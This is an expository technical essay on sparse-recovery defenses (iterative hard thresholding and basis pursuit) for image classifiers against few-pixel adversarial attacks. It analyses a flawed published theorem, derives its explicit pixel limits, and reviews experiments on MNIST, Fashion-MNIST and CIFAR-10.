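The defense keeps the k largest coefficients and the t largest pixel entries, whereas the 2008 method, ordinary IHT, would keep the k + t largest entries of the combined list, whichever half they came from. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) supplied the theory for such changes. It replaced the condition "at most K nonzero entries" with a set of permitted patterns of nonzero entries, and replaced the thresholding step with a search for the closest list that fits one of the patterns. Its patterns were trees and blocks. On a test signal of 1,024 values with 80 random measurements,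 the relative error of IHT fell from 0.627 to 0.080 when the algorithm was restricted to tree patterns.

For waves and pixels the pattern is simple, and finding the best fit only requires sorting each half separately. The benefit of separate limits is that the condition for recovery is easier to meet. If any k + t entries may be nonzero, the recovery guarantee has to cover an even split between waves and pixels, so it requires (k + t)²/4 to be small compared with n. With separate limits, it requires kt to be small compared with n. For k = 40 and t = 1, these quantities are about 420 and 40.

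Blumensath and Davies cautioned that, in numerical studies, IHT recovered typical signals less well than several competing methods, including ℓ1 minimization, although its guarantees were just as good. They explained that the guarantees describe the worst case, which experiments with random signals rarely reach. The worst case is the relevant one for a defense, since an attacker will look for it, but a good worst-case bound is not evidence that IHT is the best choice on ordinary images.

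### The theorem

Write x̂ₖ for the list that keeps the k largest entries of x̂, and r = x̂ − x̂ₖ for the tail. Suppose that F is orthonormal and that c is bounded by a constant, so that no entry of F is much larger than 1/√n. Suppose also that the attacker changed at most t pixels. The main theorem of Bafna and colleagues states that after a number of rounds proportional to log(‖x‖ + ‖e‖), the returned list x̂⁽ᵀ⁾ satisfies two bounds:

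1. No single coefficient of x̂⁽ᵀ⁾ − x̂ₖ exceeds a constant times √(t/n)·‖r‖.
2. The length ‖x̂⁽ᵀ⁾ − x̂ₖ‖ is at most a constant times √(kt/n)·‖r‖.

The second bound follows from the first because the difference between two k-sparse lists has at most 2k nonzero entries, so its Euclidean length is at most √(2k) times its largest entry. The size of the corruption affects only the number of rounds. If kt is much smaller than n, the error is a small fraction of the tail, which is the part of the image that compression would discard.

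This statement is missing a condition. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, noticed that the proof uses a lemma that requires t = O(n/k), meaning that kt is at most some constant times n. They write that the condition "appears to have been accidentally dropped" from the theorem. The conference version also lacks it.

Without it the theorem is false. It would cover an attacker who replaces every pixel with those of another picture. A less extreme failure needs only two changed pixels out of 16. In the Hadamard basis one can choose four waves whose sum is a black picture with four bright pixels:

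w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄,

where each w is a wave with coefficient 1 and each s is a single pixel of brightness 1. Moving terms across gives

w₁ + w₂ − s₁ − s₂ = −w₃ − w₄ + s₃ + s₄.

The image on the left is made of two waves, and an attacker has darkened two of its pixels. The image on the right is made of two other waves, and the attacker has brightened two other pixels. The resulting pictures are identical. Neither clean image has a tail, so if the theorem held for k = t = 2, an algorithm could recover both from the same data, which is impossible. The same thing happens in larger Hadamard bases, with 64 pixels, 256 and so on, whenever k and t both equal √n/2. A product kt of n/4 is therefore already too large for a guarantee of this kind.

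### Why only the largest coefficients

The theorem compares the result with x̂ₖ rather than x̂ because trying to recover all of x̂ could produce an error of about ‖r‖ even if the attacker changed only one pixel, as the 16-pixel image illustrates.

Let image A have brightness 4 everywhere except for one pixel of brightness 6, and let image B be the same but with brightness 2 at that pixel. Their flat coefficients are 16.5 and 15.5. Their other coefficients are 0.5 or −0.5, so with k = 1 each image has a tail of length 1.94. An attacker can turn A into B by changing one pixel, so a defender who receives B can't tell whether it is a clean B or an attacked A. The two images are 4 apart, so any image the defender outputs is at least 2 away from one of them, which is slightly more than the length of the tail.

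The flat coefficients of the two images, however, differ by only 1. IHT settles on 16 for either image, which is off by 0.5 in both cases. This error is about a quarter of the tail, and √(t/n) is also a quarter for t = 1 and n = 16. A single pixel spreads its energy evenly over all 16 waves, so most of it lands in the tail and only a little in the flat coefficient.

This also supports Bafna and colleagues' claim, made without proof, that their bounds are the best possible up to constants. The example scales directly for one changed pixel in a Hadamard basis. Each of the k large coefficients remains uncertain by about ‖r‖/√n, so together they are uncertain by about √(k/n)·‖r‖. For more pixels, the attacker chooses a set whose contributions add up on the same k waves, as the four pixels above do, and the uncertainty grows to about √(kt/n)·‖r‖.

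### The uncertainty lemma

The proof rests on an uncertainty lemma, the bound already used for waves, now applied in both directions. If v has at most s nonzero entries, then no entry of Fv or F⁻¹v exceeds

√(cs/n)·‖v‖.

For F⁻¹, this is the earlier limit on how bright an image made of few waves can be at any pixel. F has the same entries in a different order, so t pixels can't concentrate their energy in a few waves either. The last step of the proof depends on this second fact.

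Results of this type go back to Heisenberg's work on quantum mechanics in 1927. In *The uncertainty principle*, Wigderson and Wigderson (2020) trace the version for finite lists to David Donoho and Philip Stark, who worked on signal processing and proved in 1989 that the number of nonzero pixels times the number of nonzero Fourier coefficients is at least n. Their proof used the algebraic structure of the Fourier matrix, but Wigderson and Wigderson show that a limit on the size of the entries and a weak form of invertibility are enough.

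The lemma gives the same result. Suppose a picture p has s nonzero pixels and k nonzero coefficients. Its length ‖p‖ is at most √s times its largest pixel, and the largest pixel is at most √(ck/n)·‖p‖. So 1 ≤ √(cks/n), and therefore ks ≥ n/c. For the Fourier and Hadamard transforms, c = 1, so ks is at least n. The picture made of four waves and four pixels meets this limit exactly, with 4 × 4 = 16.

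The lemma doesn't support extending the result to the usual kinds of wavelets, although Bafna and colleagues say that their techniques extend to wavelets, and Dhaliwal and Hambrook list wavelets among the transforms their results cover. The finest wavelets in a two-dimensional Haar basis each cover a 2 × 2 pixel block with entries of ±1/2, so c equals n/4 and the bound is useless. An attacker could add one of these wavelets to an image by changing four pixels.

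### The stacked matrix preserves length

The small overlap between waves and pixels has already shown that the stacked matrix nearly preserves length. For a list u with at most k nonzero coefficients and a corruption d with at most t nonzero pixels, ‖F⁻¹u + d‖² lies between

(1 − √(ckt/n))·(‖u‖² + ‖d‖²) and (1 + √(ckt/n))·(‖u‖² + ‖d‖²).

The convergence argument needs this property for lists with up to 3k waves and 3t pixels, for which the constant is δ = 3√(ckt/n). Requiring δ ≤ 0.1 gives kt ≤ n/(900c), which is the missing condition on t.

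Dhaliwal and Hambrook prove both the lower and the upper limit in a different way. They fix k waves and t pixels and form the k × t table of the overlap of each wave with each pixel. No entry exceeds √(c/n), so a standard bound on eigenvalues gives the same constant, √(ckt/n).

Bafna and colleagues define the restricted isometry property with unsquared lengths, but the convergence theorem they borrow from Baraniuk and colleagues uses squared lengths. A constant of 0.1 for unsquared lengths becomes as much as 0.21 for squared ones, which is too large for the borrowed theorem. The mismatch is harmless because the calculation with the overlap gives the squared version directly.

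Proving the property for a particular matrix is unusual, and one of the conference reviewers of the paper by Bafna and colleagues singled this out as an interesting feature of the work. Baraniuk and colleagues note that checking the property for an arbitrary matrix is computationally intractable in general, and the field mostly relies on random matrices, which have it with high probability. The defender can't choose the measurements at random, because the received image is the only data available. But the stacked matrix has half as many rows as columns, far more than is typical in compressive sensing, and this partly makes up for its lack of randomness.

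### Why the error shrinks

For the convergence step Bafna and colleagues cite a theorem of Baraniuk and colleagues: if δ ≤ 0.1, then after T rounds the estimate of the stacked list v = [x̂ₖ; e] is wrong by at most

2⁻ᵀ‖v‖ + 4‖β‖,

where β is the noise in the measurements. Baraniuk and colleagues proved the corresponding result for another algorithm and wrote only that IHT needs "a few modifications". The argument is short enough to give here, following Blumensath and Davies.

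Let vᵢ be the current estimate and let a = vᵢ + Mᵀ(y − Mvᵢ) be the corrected list before thresholding. The next estimate, vᵢ₊₁, is the closest list to a that has k nonzero coefficients and t nonzero pixels. The true list v also has that form, so vᵢ₊₁ is at least as close to a as v is. This also holds when distances are measured only over the positions where v or vᵢ₊₁ is nonzero. By the triangle inequality, the distance from vᵢ₊₁ to v is at most twice the distance from a to v on those positions.

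That distance has two sources. Substituting y = Mv + β gives

a − v = (I − MᵀM)(vᵢ − v) + Mᵀβ.

If M preserved length exactly, MᵀM would act as the identity and the old error would vanish in one round. Here M nearly preserves the length of every list supported on the positions of v, vᵢ and vᵢ₊₁, at most 3k waves and 3t pixels in all. On those positions I − MᵀM shrinks any list to at most δ times its length. The noise term adds at most √(1 + δ)·‖β‖. With δ = 0.1,

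new error ≤ 0.2 × old error + 2.1‖β‖.

If we start from an estimate of zero and repeat this T times, the error is at most 0.2ᵀ‖v‖ + 2.7‖β‖, which is within the bound that Bafna and colleagues cite.

For the stacked matrix, I − MᵀM has zero diagonal blocks and off-diagonal blocks −F and −F⁻¹. So the pixel errors of one round determine the coefficient errors of the next, and vice versa. This is why the odd and even rounds of the 16-pixel example form two separate sequences. The theorem doesn't cover that example, since its δ would be 0.75, but the algorithm still converges on it.

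In the defense, the noise is the inverse transform of the tail, β = F⁻¹r, so ‖β‖ = ‖r‖. After about log₂(‖v‖/‖r‖) rounds, the term 2⁻ᵀ‖v‖ falls below ‖r‖, and the estimates of both the coefficients and the corruption are within 5‖r‖ of their true values.

The theorem's count of rounds, log(‖x‖ + ‖e‖), leaves out the length of the tail. It can't be right as written, because it changes if brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1. For an exactly sparse image, with r = 0, the printed theorem also implies zero error after finitely many rounds. But Blumensath and Davies point out that IHT needs infinitely many rounds to reduce the error to zero, as the 16-pixel example suggests. Dhaliwal and Hambrook repair the statement by adding an arbitrarily small error ε to the bound and letting the number of rounds grow with log(1/ε).

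### From the whole error to each coefficient

The argument so far bounds the total error in the coefficients by 5‖r‖. The theorem's bound is much smaller, of order √(kt/n) times the tail. We get the extra factor by applying the uncertainty lemma again to the remaining error in the corruption estimate.

In its last round, the algorithm computes F(y − e′), where e′ is the current corruption estimate, and keeps the k largest entries. Since y = F⁻¹x̂ + e,

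F(y − e′) = x̂ + F(e − e′).

The list e − e′ has at most 2t nonzero entries and a length of at most 5‖r‖. By the lemma, no entry of F(e − e′) exceeds

η = 5√(2ct/n)·‖r‖.

Therefore, before the final thresholding, each of the n coefficients is within η of its true value. The remaining pixel error may be as large in norm as the tail, but it is spread across all the coefficients and changes each one only slightly.

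The theorem also needs a proof that if every estimated coefficient is within η of its true value before thresholding, the k largest are within a constant times η of x̂ₖ afterwards. This holds when the k-th largest coefficient of the clean image exceeds the next one by more than 2η, because errors of at most η then can't change which waves are the k largest. Without such a gap, two nearly equal coefficients can switch order, and the algorithm then drops a wave that belongs to x̂ₖ and keeps one that doesn't. Each of these errors is as large as the coefficient involved, however small η is.

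### When two coefficients trade places

A single changed pixel can cause the swap. Suppose the 16-pixel image has a coefficient of 16 on the flat wave and 15 on a second wave, which is positive on half the pixels and negative on the others. The clean pixels then have brightness 7.75 or 0.25. With k = 1, the correct answer is only the 16 on the flat wave. The attacker lowers one of the dark pixels by 12.

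In round 1, IHT finds 13 on the flat wave and 18 on the second, and keeps the second. In round 2 it has a good corruption estimate and returns 15.94 on the flat wave. But the later odd rounds repeat the error of round 1, returning 16.19 and then 16.07 on the second wave, while the later even rounds return 16.93 and then 17.00 on the flat one. The algorithm keeps alternating between two different pictures, so its output depends on whether T is odd or even.

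On larger images, the same construction works with a second coefficient that is a fraction 1/n smaller than the first. The theorem would then require the error to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but in half of the rounds the error stays as large as the coefficient. The flaw is therefore in the theorem as well as its proof, even with the condition on t restored. Dhaliwal and Hambrook repeat the faulty step when they rederive the 2018 bounds. Their own main theorem isn't affected because it stops one step earlier, bounding the error by a constant times ‖r‖, plus ε.

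A useful part of the stronger result does survive without the gap. Suppose the algorithm keeps wave j in place of wave i. Then the estimate for i was no larger than the estimate for j. Both estimates are within η of the truth, so

|x̂ᵢ| ≤ |x̂ⱼ| + 2η.

The algorithm can replace one of the true k largest coefficients with one outside that set only if the two are almost equal in magnitude. Every coefficient it keeps is therefore within η of its true value, and every coefficient it drops is at most 2η larger than the (k + 1)-th largest in the clean image.

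Adding up these errors over all the waves bounds the distance to the full clean image, tail included:

‖x̂⁽ᵀ⁾ − x̂‖ ≤ (1 + 16√(ckt/n))·‖r‖.

No image made of k waves can be closer to the clean image than ‖r‖. So when kt is small compared with n, the repaired image approximates the clean image nearly as well as the best k-wave approximation does. But the claim that the two approximations must be nearly the same is false. The distance to x̂ₖ can be about 1.4‖r‖, because a swap removes one wave and adds another of about the same strength.

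The difference matters for the defense because the classifier was trained only on images of the form x̂ₖ. In a photograph, the near-tie would usually be between minor waves, while the k − 1 stronger ones stay in place, so the picture would look much the same with either. But near-ties are probably common. When k is 40 and the image has 784 coefficients, there is no reason to expect the 41st largest to be clearly smaller than the 40th. An attacker who knows the defense could then use a few well-chosen pixels to control which of the weaker waves reach the classifier.

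## How many changed pixels the guarantee covers

The recovery theorem requires kt to be small compared with n. To find out how small, we need explicit constants, which Dhaliwal and Hambrook provide. Bafna and colleagues relied on a convergence theorem that needs a restricted isometry constant δ of at most 0.1. Dhaliwal and Hambrook use one adapted from a textbook, which needs only δ < 1/√3. For lists of 3k waves and 3t pixels, δ = 3√(ckt/n), so the condition becomes

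27ckt/n < 1.

This allows kt to be about 33 times larger than δ ≤ 0.1 does.

### Putting numbers into the theorem

The constant c is 2 for a one-dimensional DCT, which treats the image as one long list of pixels, and 4 for the two-dimensional DCT. The table shows how large kt may be in each case. These limits are calculated from Dhaliwal and Hambrook's published inequalities, and their paper does not report them. The last two columns use a looser bound, 8ckt/n < 1, which gives a weaker guarantee.

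| Image | n | Main bound, c = 2 | Main bound, c = 4 | Looser bound, c = 2 | Looser bound, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 784 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 49 | 24.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 64 | 32 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 929 | 465 | 3,136 | 1,568 |

Bafna and colleagues kept 40 coefficients for MNIST. One changed pixel then gives kt = 40, which is above both limits of the main bound, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one pixel. To cover one changed pixel, the defender would have to keep at most 14 coefficients with c = 2, or 7 with c = 4.

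A larger image doesn't necessarily help, because it usually needs more waves. We can rewrite the condition as a limit on k/n, the share of coefficients kept:

k/n < 1/(27ct).

With the two-dimensional DCT, the guarantee covers one changed pixel only if the defense keeps less than 0.93% of the coefficients, whatever the size of the image. Bafna and colleagues kept 5.1% for MNIST, which exceeds this limit. They suggest correcting large photographs block by block, as JPEG does. But in an 8 × 8 block, the number of kept coefficients (k) times the number of changed pixels (t) would have to stay below 0.59, so the guarantee wouldn't cover even one changed pixel with only one coefficient kept.

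For CIFAR-10, Dhaliwal and Hambrook process each colour channel as a separate image of 1,024 pixels. Against the stronger attacks, they used IHT to recover 500 coefficients per channel, at least 26 times the limit for one changed pixel. To test the guarantee, they used much smaller values, k = 5 and t = 3 for CIFAR-10 and k = 4 and t = 3 for MNIST. The products kt, 15 and 12, satisfy the condition for c = 2 but not for c = 4.

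A further test, against the one-pixel attack, used CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 125 × 125 pixels. With n = 15,625 and one changed pixel per channel, the condition allows 289 coefficients if c = 2, and the test used 275. This calculation holds only if the attacker changes the pixel after the enlargement, because a pixel changed in the original photograph becomes roughly 15 pixels in the enlarged one.

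A sticker changes far more pixels than the guarantee allows. A round sticker 80 pixels across covers about 5,000 pixels, while the limit on kt for a 224 × 224 image is 929 at best, so the condition fails even at k = 1. Higher resolution wouldn't help, because the sticker would still cover a tenth of the image. With t/n = 0.1, the condition becomes ck < 0.37, which is impossible because c and k are both at least 1. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that the sticker is larger than their algorithm can tolerate.

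Even when the condition holds, the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. Dhaliwal and Hambrook bound the final error by τ times the length of the tail, where

τ = √3·√(1 + 2√(ckt/n)) / (1 − √(27ckt/n)).

As kt approaches the limit, the denominator approaches zero. For an MNIST image with k = 7, t = 1 and c = 4, τ is about 113. Returning a blank image regardless of the input would give an error of ‖x̂ₖ‖, the length of the vector of seven coefficients to be recovered. The guarantee is better than that only if the tail is less than 1/113 as long as this vector, and seven coefficients almost certainly can't describe a handwritten digit that well.

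### What the looser bound gives up

The looser bound allows kt to be more than three times as large. With c = 2, it covers one changed pixel in an MNIST image at k = 40. But the error it permits, once the algorithm has converged, is

2/(1 − √(8ckt/n)) · (‖r‖ + ‖e‖),

where r is the tail. The length of the corruption, ‖e‖, now appears in the bound, so a stronger change to the same pixel permits a larger error, which recovery was meant to prevent. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ‖e‖ can't exceed √t, so the bound stays finite, but it no longer shows that the algorithm has removed the damage.

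In fact, plain sparse projection has a better guarantee. Projection keeps the k largest entries of Fy = x̂ + Fe. The result is at least as close to Fy as x̂ₖ is, since both have at most k nonzero entries. By the triangle inequality, its distance from x̂ₖ is therefore at most

2‖Fy − x̂ₖ‖ = 2‖r + Fe‖ ≤ 2(‖r‖ + ‖e‖).

This holds for every k and t, with no condition on n. The factor in the looser bound is always greater than 2, so this bound never guarantees more than the defender would get by skipping the recovery step.

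### When two splits fit the same image

The number 27 comes from a proof about one algorithm, and a better algorithm or proof might lower it. But no algorithm can succeed if two different clean images, each with a permitted corruption, produce the same received image.

Suppose that

F⁻¹u + e = F⁻¹u′ + e′,

where u and u′ each have at most k nonzero entries, and e and e′ at most t. Moving terms across gives

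F⁻¹(u − u′) = e′ − e.

Both sides are the same picture. The left side shows that it consists of at most 2k waves, and the right side that it has at most 2t nonzero pixels. By the uncertainty lemma, a picture that isn't blank must satisfy 2k · 2t ≥ n/c. So if

4kt < n/c,

the picture is blank and the two splits are identical. Riegler and Bölcskei (2018), in *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery*, credit the product bound behind this argument to Elad and Bruckstein, who proved it for any pair of orthonormal bases.

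For MNIST, this condition allows kt up to 98 with c = 2 and up to 49 with c = 4, nearly seven times the limits for IHT. At k = 40, it covers two changed pixels with c = 2 and one with c = 4. It applies to exactly sparse images, and it doesn't provide a practical algorithm. There are about 10⁶⁷ ways to choose 40 waves out of 784, too many to try.

If the defender already knows which pixels the attacker changed, the two corruptions can differ only at those t pixels, so the condition relaxes to 2kt < n/c. Riegler and Bölcskei prove that basis pursuit also finds the right answer under this condition. The relaxed condition helps little with the sticker, which covers 5,000 pixels. With the two-dimensional DCT, kt may be as large as 6,272, so the guarantee still allows only one wave.

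For the discrete Fourier transform, the condition 4kt < n/c can't be improved in general, because of a signal called the Dirac comb. In a row of 16 pixels numbered from 0 to 15, the comb is 1 at pixels 0, 4, 8 and 12 and 0 elsewhere. Its transform is the same comb, so the four spikes equal the sum of the four waves with frequencies 0, 4, 8 and 12. We can divide these waves and spikes between two images, much as with the Hadamard waves earlier. Image A is the sum of waves 0 and 8, and image B is minus the sum of waves 4 and 12. The attacker can turn both into the same image by lowering two of the comb's pixels in A and raising the other two in B.

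| | Pixels 0, 8 | Pixels 4, 12 | Pixels 2, 6, 10, 14 | Odd pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image A | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Attacker's change to A | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean image B | −½ | −½ | ½ | 0 |
| Attacker's change to B | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Received image, in both cases | −½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Here k = t = 2 and c = 1, so 4kt equals n/c exactly, and the received image already has two valid splits.

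The DCT has similar patterns, some of which fit the image sizes in the experiments. One such pattern in a 28 × 28 image consists of the eight pixels where rows 4 and 25 meet columns 4, 11, 18 and 25. The even spacing of the columns cancels every horizontal frequency except 0, 8, 16 and 24. The two rows mirror each other, which cancels the odd vertical frequencies, and their position cancels 4, 12 and 20, leaving 11 vertical frequencies. The pattern is therefore a sum of only 4 × 11 = 44 waves. Dividing the waves and pixels in half, as in the comb example, gives two images of 22 waves each that become identical after four pixels of each are changed. Scaling the pattern down and adding the same grey to both images keeps every brightness in the valid range.

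At k = 40, no algorithm can undo every possible change to four pixels of a 28 × 28 image. The uniqueness condition covers changes to one pixel, so the true limit for exactly sparse images is one, two or three pixels. In Dhaliwal and Hambrook's tests, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 15 pixels per MNIST digit.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook kept 500 coefficients for CIFAR-10, which is too many for the guarantee to cover even one changed pixel. Two pixels that mirror each other across the middle of a 32 × 32 image are a sum of at most 512 waves, because half the vertical frequencies cancel. This gives two images of at most 256 waves each that an attacker can make identical by changing one pixel in each. Sparsity alone can't rule out these images, but a defender with a better description of real images could, because they don't look like digits or photographs.

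### From band-limited signals to spikes and waves

The idea of removing sparse damage from a signal made of few frequencies predates compressive sensing by decades. In his 1965 doctoral thesis, Benjamin Logan found that a band-limited signal, which contains no frequencies outside a fixed range, can be recovered perfectly from noise of any strength if the noise affects a small enough part of the signal. To recover it, one chooses the band-limited signal with the smallest total absolute difference from the received one.

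Riegler and Bölcskei prove a version for finite lists. If the clean signal uses only k known Fourier frequencies and the noise affects t unknown positions, recovery is perfect when kt < n/2. Under this condition, any nonzero combination of those k waves has less than half its total absolute value on any t positions. Replacing the true signal with a wrong one therefore adds more error at the clean positions than it removes at the damaged ones. The comparison of Anna's and Ben's photographs used the same argument. *Note on L sub 1 Approximation* (1990), a Bell Labs paper, examines how sensitive this kind of recovery is to errors.

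*Uncertainty principles and signal recovery* (Donoho and Stark, 1989) explains why recovery succeeds using uncertainty principles, which are usually used to prove that something is impossible. It extends the principle from intervals to arbitrary sets of times and frequencies, so that it applies to scattered gaps and noise. The extended principle explains results like Logan's. If a band-limited signal can't concentrate on the damaged positions, the remaining positions contain enough information to restore it.

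The arrangement of the changed pixels also matters. In *Signal Recovery and the Large Sieve*, Donoho and Logan (1992) proved that perfect recovery is possible whenever the density of the noise, measured relative to the signal's bandwidth, is below 1/π. Such a limit can allow a lot of noise in total if it is spread out, but a sticker packs all of its changed pixels together.

These results assume that the defender knows which frequencies the clean signal may use. Donoho and Huo (2001), in *Uncertainty principles and ideal atomic decomposition*, dropped that assumption and asked when a sum of spikes and sinusoids can be separated if both sets of positions are unknown. The DCT defense has the same recovery problem, although they did not consider an attacker. For the Fourier transform, the sparsest split is unique if k + t < √n, and basis pursuit finds it if k + t < (1 + √n)/2. At n = 784, these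 limits are 28 and 14.5. The product condition 4kt < n covers every case that k + t < √n does, because 4kt ≤ (k + t)². It also covers lopsided cases such as 40 waves and one pixel.

### Measurements chosen at random

By the mid-2000s, the field had turned to random measurements. *Robust uncertainty principles*, the 2006 paper by Candès, Romberg and Tao, considered recovering a signal made of a few spikes from a random selection of its Fourier coefficients. The number of coefficients needed for exact recovery grows only slightly faster than the number of spikes. Random measurements also make it possible to correct far more corruption. According to *Compressed sensing with corrupted observations* (Su, 2015), a guarantee for every signal limits both the number of waves and the number of corrupted entries to about √n with a full Fourier basis, while a suitable random matrix allows recovery even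 when an attacker corrupts a constant fraction of the measurements.

*Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression* (Karmalkar and Price, 2019) shows that a defender can recover a k-sparse list w from measurements y = Xw + e as long as the attacker corrupts less than about 23.9% of them. The entries of X are independent Gaussian random numbers, and the algorithm minimizes ‖y − Xw‖₁ over all lists whose absolute values sum to at most a chosen limit. The number of measurements needed is proportional to k·log(n/k), the same as without corruption up to a constant factor. The attacker may see X before choosing which measurements to corrupt, so the matrix doesn't have to be secret.

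The figure of 23.9% comes from the shape of the Gaussian distribution. Let h be the difference between a wrong answer and the right one. The entries of Xh look like Gaussian random numbers, whatever h is. An attacker who wants the algorithm to choose the wrong answer does best to corrupt the measurements where Xh is largest in absolute value. In a Gaussian sample, the largest 23.9% of entries by absolute value account for half of the total. If the attacker corrupts a smaller fraction than this, the clean measurements always outweigh the corrupted ones. Karmalkar and Price show that their algorithm can fail above 23.9%, and they leave open whether another efficient algorithm could tolerate every fraction up to one half.

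No sparse h gives an Xh concentrated on a few entries. The DCT defense differs because it has F⁻¹ in place of X, and F⁻¹h is concentrated on a few entries when h is a comb or a similar sparse pattern. If a tolerance of 23.9% applied to pixels, it would cover 187 pixels of an MNIST image, or a sticker on a tenth of a photograph.

Even with random matrices, the guarantee depends on the algorithm. Before this result, the best proven limit for an efficient algorithm for sparse regression with adversarial corruption was 1.5%. One older approach stacks X beside a scaled identity matrix and recovers both w and e, much as the DCT defense does. Its guarantee first covered a corrupted fraction of about 1/log n, and later a constant fraction that Karmalkar and Price put below 1%. They suspect that recovering e as well as w keeps this approach from coming close to 23.9%.

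A camera doesn't give the defender this choice of matrix. Each measurement is the brightness of one pixel, and the matrix that links the pixels to the sparse list is F⁻¹, because images are sparse in waves and not in a random basis. The defender could multiply the received image by a random matrix G, but the damage has already happened by then. The result is

Gy = GF⁻¹x̂ + Ge,

and since every row of G mixes all the pixels, one changed pixel affects every entry of Ge. The corruption is no longer sparse.

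The single-pixel camera, one of the applications of compressive sensing that Su lists, uses special optics to record random mixtures of light directly. But a sticker is part of the scene, so its light would enter every mixture. Random measurements would help only against someone who tampers with the readings after the sensor takes them.

### Typical damage and chosen damage

In practice, recovery often works far beyond the guarantee. Dhaliwal and Hambrook added random amounts of brightness to a few randomly placed pixels in each of 500 MNIST images and ran IHT with k = 4. They report an average of about 1.5 changed pixels, so probably no image had more than two, since a uniform draw from one to three would average 2. The average error in the recovered coefficients was 0.19, while the 2018 bound, with its constants filled in, allowed about 10.2 on average. They also found that the defense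 still restored much of a network's accuracy when attacks changed an average of 15 to 34 pixels. They suggest that the stacked matrix may nearly preserve the length of "most" sparse lists, if not all.

This explanation has good theoretical support. In *Quantitative Robust Uncertainty Principles and Optimally Sparse Decompositions* (results presented in 2004), Candès and Romberg call the worst case fragile. Most frequencies of a comb cancel only if the positions and heights of its spikes match exactly. If the spikes stay in place but their heights change, the Fourier transform is almost always nonzero everywhere. Candès and Romberg prove that, for almost all choices of a set of pixels and a set of waves, no picture can have all its nonzero pixels in the first set and all its waves in the second unless the combined size of the sets is at least of order n/√(log n), compared with 2√n in the worst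 case.

The gap between the typical and worst-case limits depends on the signal size, n. For n = 50,176, the explicit formula gives a typical limit of about 2,870 positions at its weakest probability setting, against 448 in the worst case. For n = 784, the proven limits are 57 and 56. The simulations did much better than the worst-case theory predicts, as did the experiments on digits.

Some regular patterns of damage are also easier to recover from than their size suggests. Riegler and Bölcskei discuss damage to evenly spaced positions in a signal made of consecutive frequencies. For a signal with 1,600 entries, 40 damaged positions and 40 frequencies, the general bound allows the signal's entire Euclidean norm to lie on the damaged positions, which would make recovery hopeless. In fact, at most 16% of the norm can lie there.

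None of this protects against an attacker who knows the transform and can choose which pixels to change. Results that hold for almost all positions assume that the changed pixels and the waves are both random, and neither is. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so their largest coefficients are clustered, and the attacker can cluster the changed pixels too. Low-frequency waves can add up to a single bright spot, which is hard to distinguish from a small sticker. Clustering both the waves and the changed pixels is close to the worst arrangement for the defense, and an attacker can produce it with a sticker, without any calculation.

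Choosing an image size that excludes exact combs doesn't help much either. When n is prime, the numbers of nonzero pixels and nonzero Fourier coefficients in any nonblank image add up to more than n. In a list of 787 entries, three more than an MNIST digit has, a split with 40 waves would therefore be unique for up to 353 changed entries. But uniqueness only means that two different splits can't produce exactly the same list, and the lists they produce can still be nearly identical. A sum of 80 consecutive low frequencies can put nearly all of its energy into a run of 80 entries. Splitting that sum in half gives two images of 40 waves that are almost indistinguishable after 40 changes to each. Real images always have a tail, which can easily be larger than the remaining difference.

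## Iterative thresholding and basis pursuit tested on small images

An attacker can build the worst cases for sparse recovery only by knowing that the defense uses it. Between 2018 and 2021, three teams tested sparse recovery against attacks designed without that knowledge. They ran few-pixel attacks on a classifier, then repaired the altered images and classified them again.

This was normal practice in 2018. Researchers now expect at least an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense, and even that can miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. The accuracies from these early tests are therefore no longer good evidence of security. They still show that, against attacks not designed to defeat them, the algorithms remove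 far more damage than the theorems guarantee.

### Digits and clothes

Bafna and colleagues used the same small network design for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, a pooling step after each, a layer of 128 units, and ten outputs. They trained it only on projected images (k = 40 for digits and 35 for clothes), for ten passes over the data. The attacker picked a wrong label at random for each image and tried to make the network predict it.

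JSMA, which brightens the most useful pixels first, was tested repeatedly with budgets fixed in advance, up to 55 pixels. Without an attack, the network correctly classified 98.7% of digits and 88.5% of clothing images.

| Pixels changed | Digits, attacked | Digits, repaired | Clothes, attacked | Clothes, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.4% | 97.7% | 83.3% | 87.8% |
| 10 | 83.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 86.9% |
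| 20 | 57.5% | 90.8% | 41.6% | 85.3% |
| 30 | 41.0% | 86.1% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| 40 | 32.4% | 81.3% | 20.3% | 82.7% |
| 55 | 31.1% | 77.7% | 16.5% | 80.2% |

With 30 changed pixels, iterative hard thresholding (IHT) restored about 92% of the accuracy lost on clothing images and 78% of that lost on digits. The recovery guarantee covers none of these pixel budgets, but IHT worked fairly well even with 55 changed pixels. JSMA chooses pixels for their effect on the network, and such pixels rarely form the regular patterns that resemble a sum of a few waves.

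The results for digits look less reassuring in terms of error rate. The network mislabelled 1.3% of clean digits and 13.9% of repaired digits at 30 pixels, a more than tenfold increase. For clothes, the error rate rose from 11.5% to 16.9%.

The second test used Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack, which fooled the network on every image. The repair restored accuracy on clothes to 85.7%, compared with 87.8% on clean images. On digits, it restored accuracy only to 72.8%, compared with 99.0% on clean images.

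The number of pixels this attack changes varies by image, and IHT needs to be given the number to remove. Bafna and colleagues gave the defender the exact number for each image, though not the positions or sizes of the changes. A real attacker wouldn't supply that number, so the defender would have to guess. Too low a guess leaves some altered pixels in the picture, while too high a guess makes IHT also subtract undamaged pixels that the waves fit badly. Bafna and colleagues reported no results with a wrong guess, so it is hard to say how much the exact number helped.

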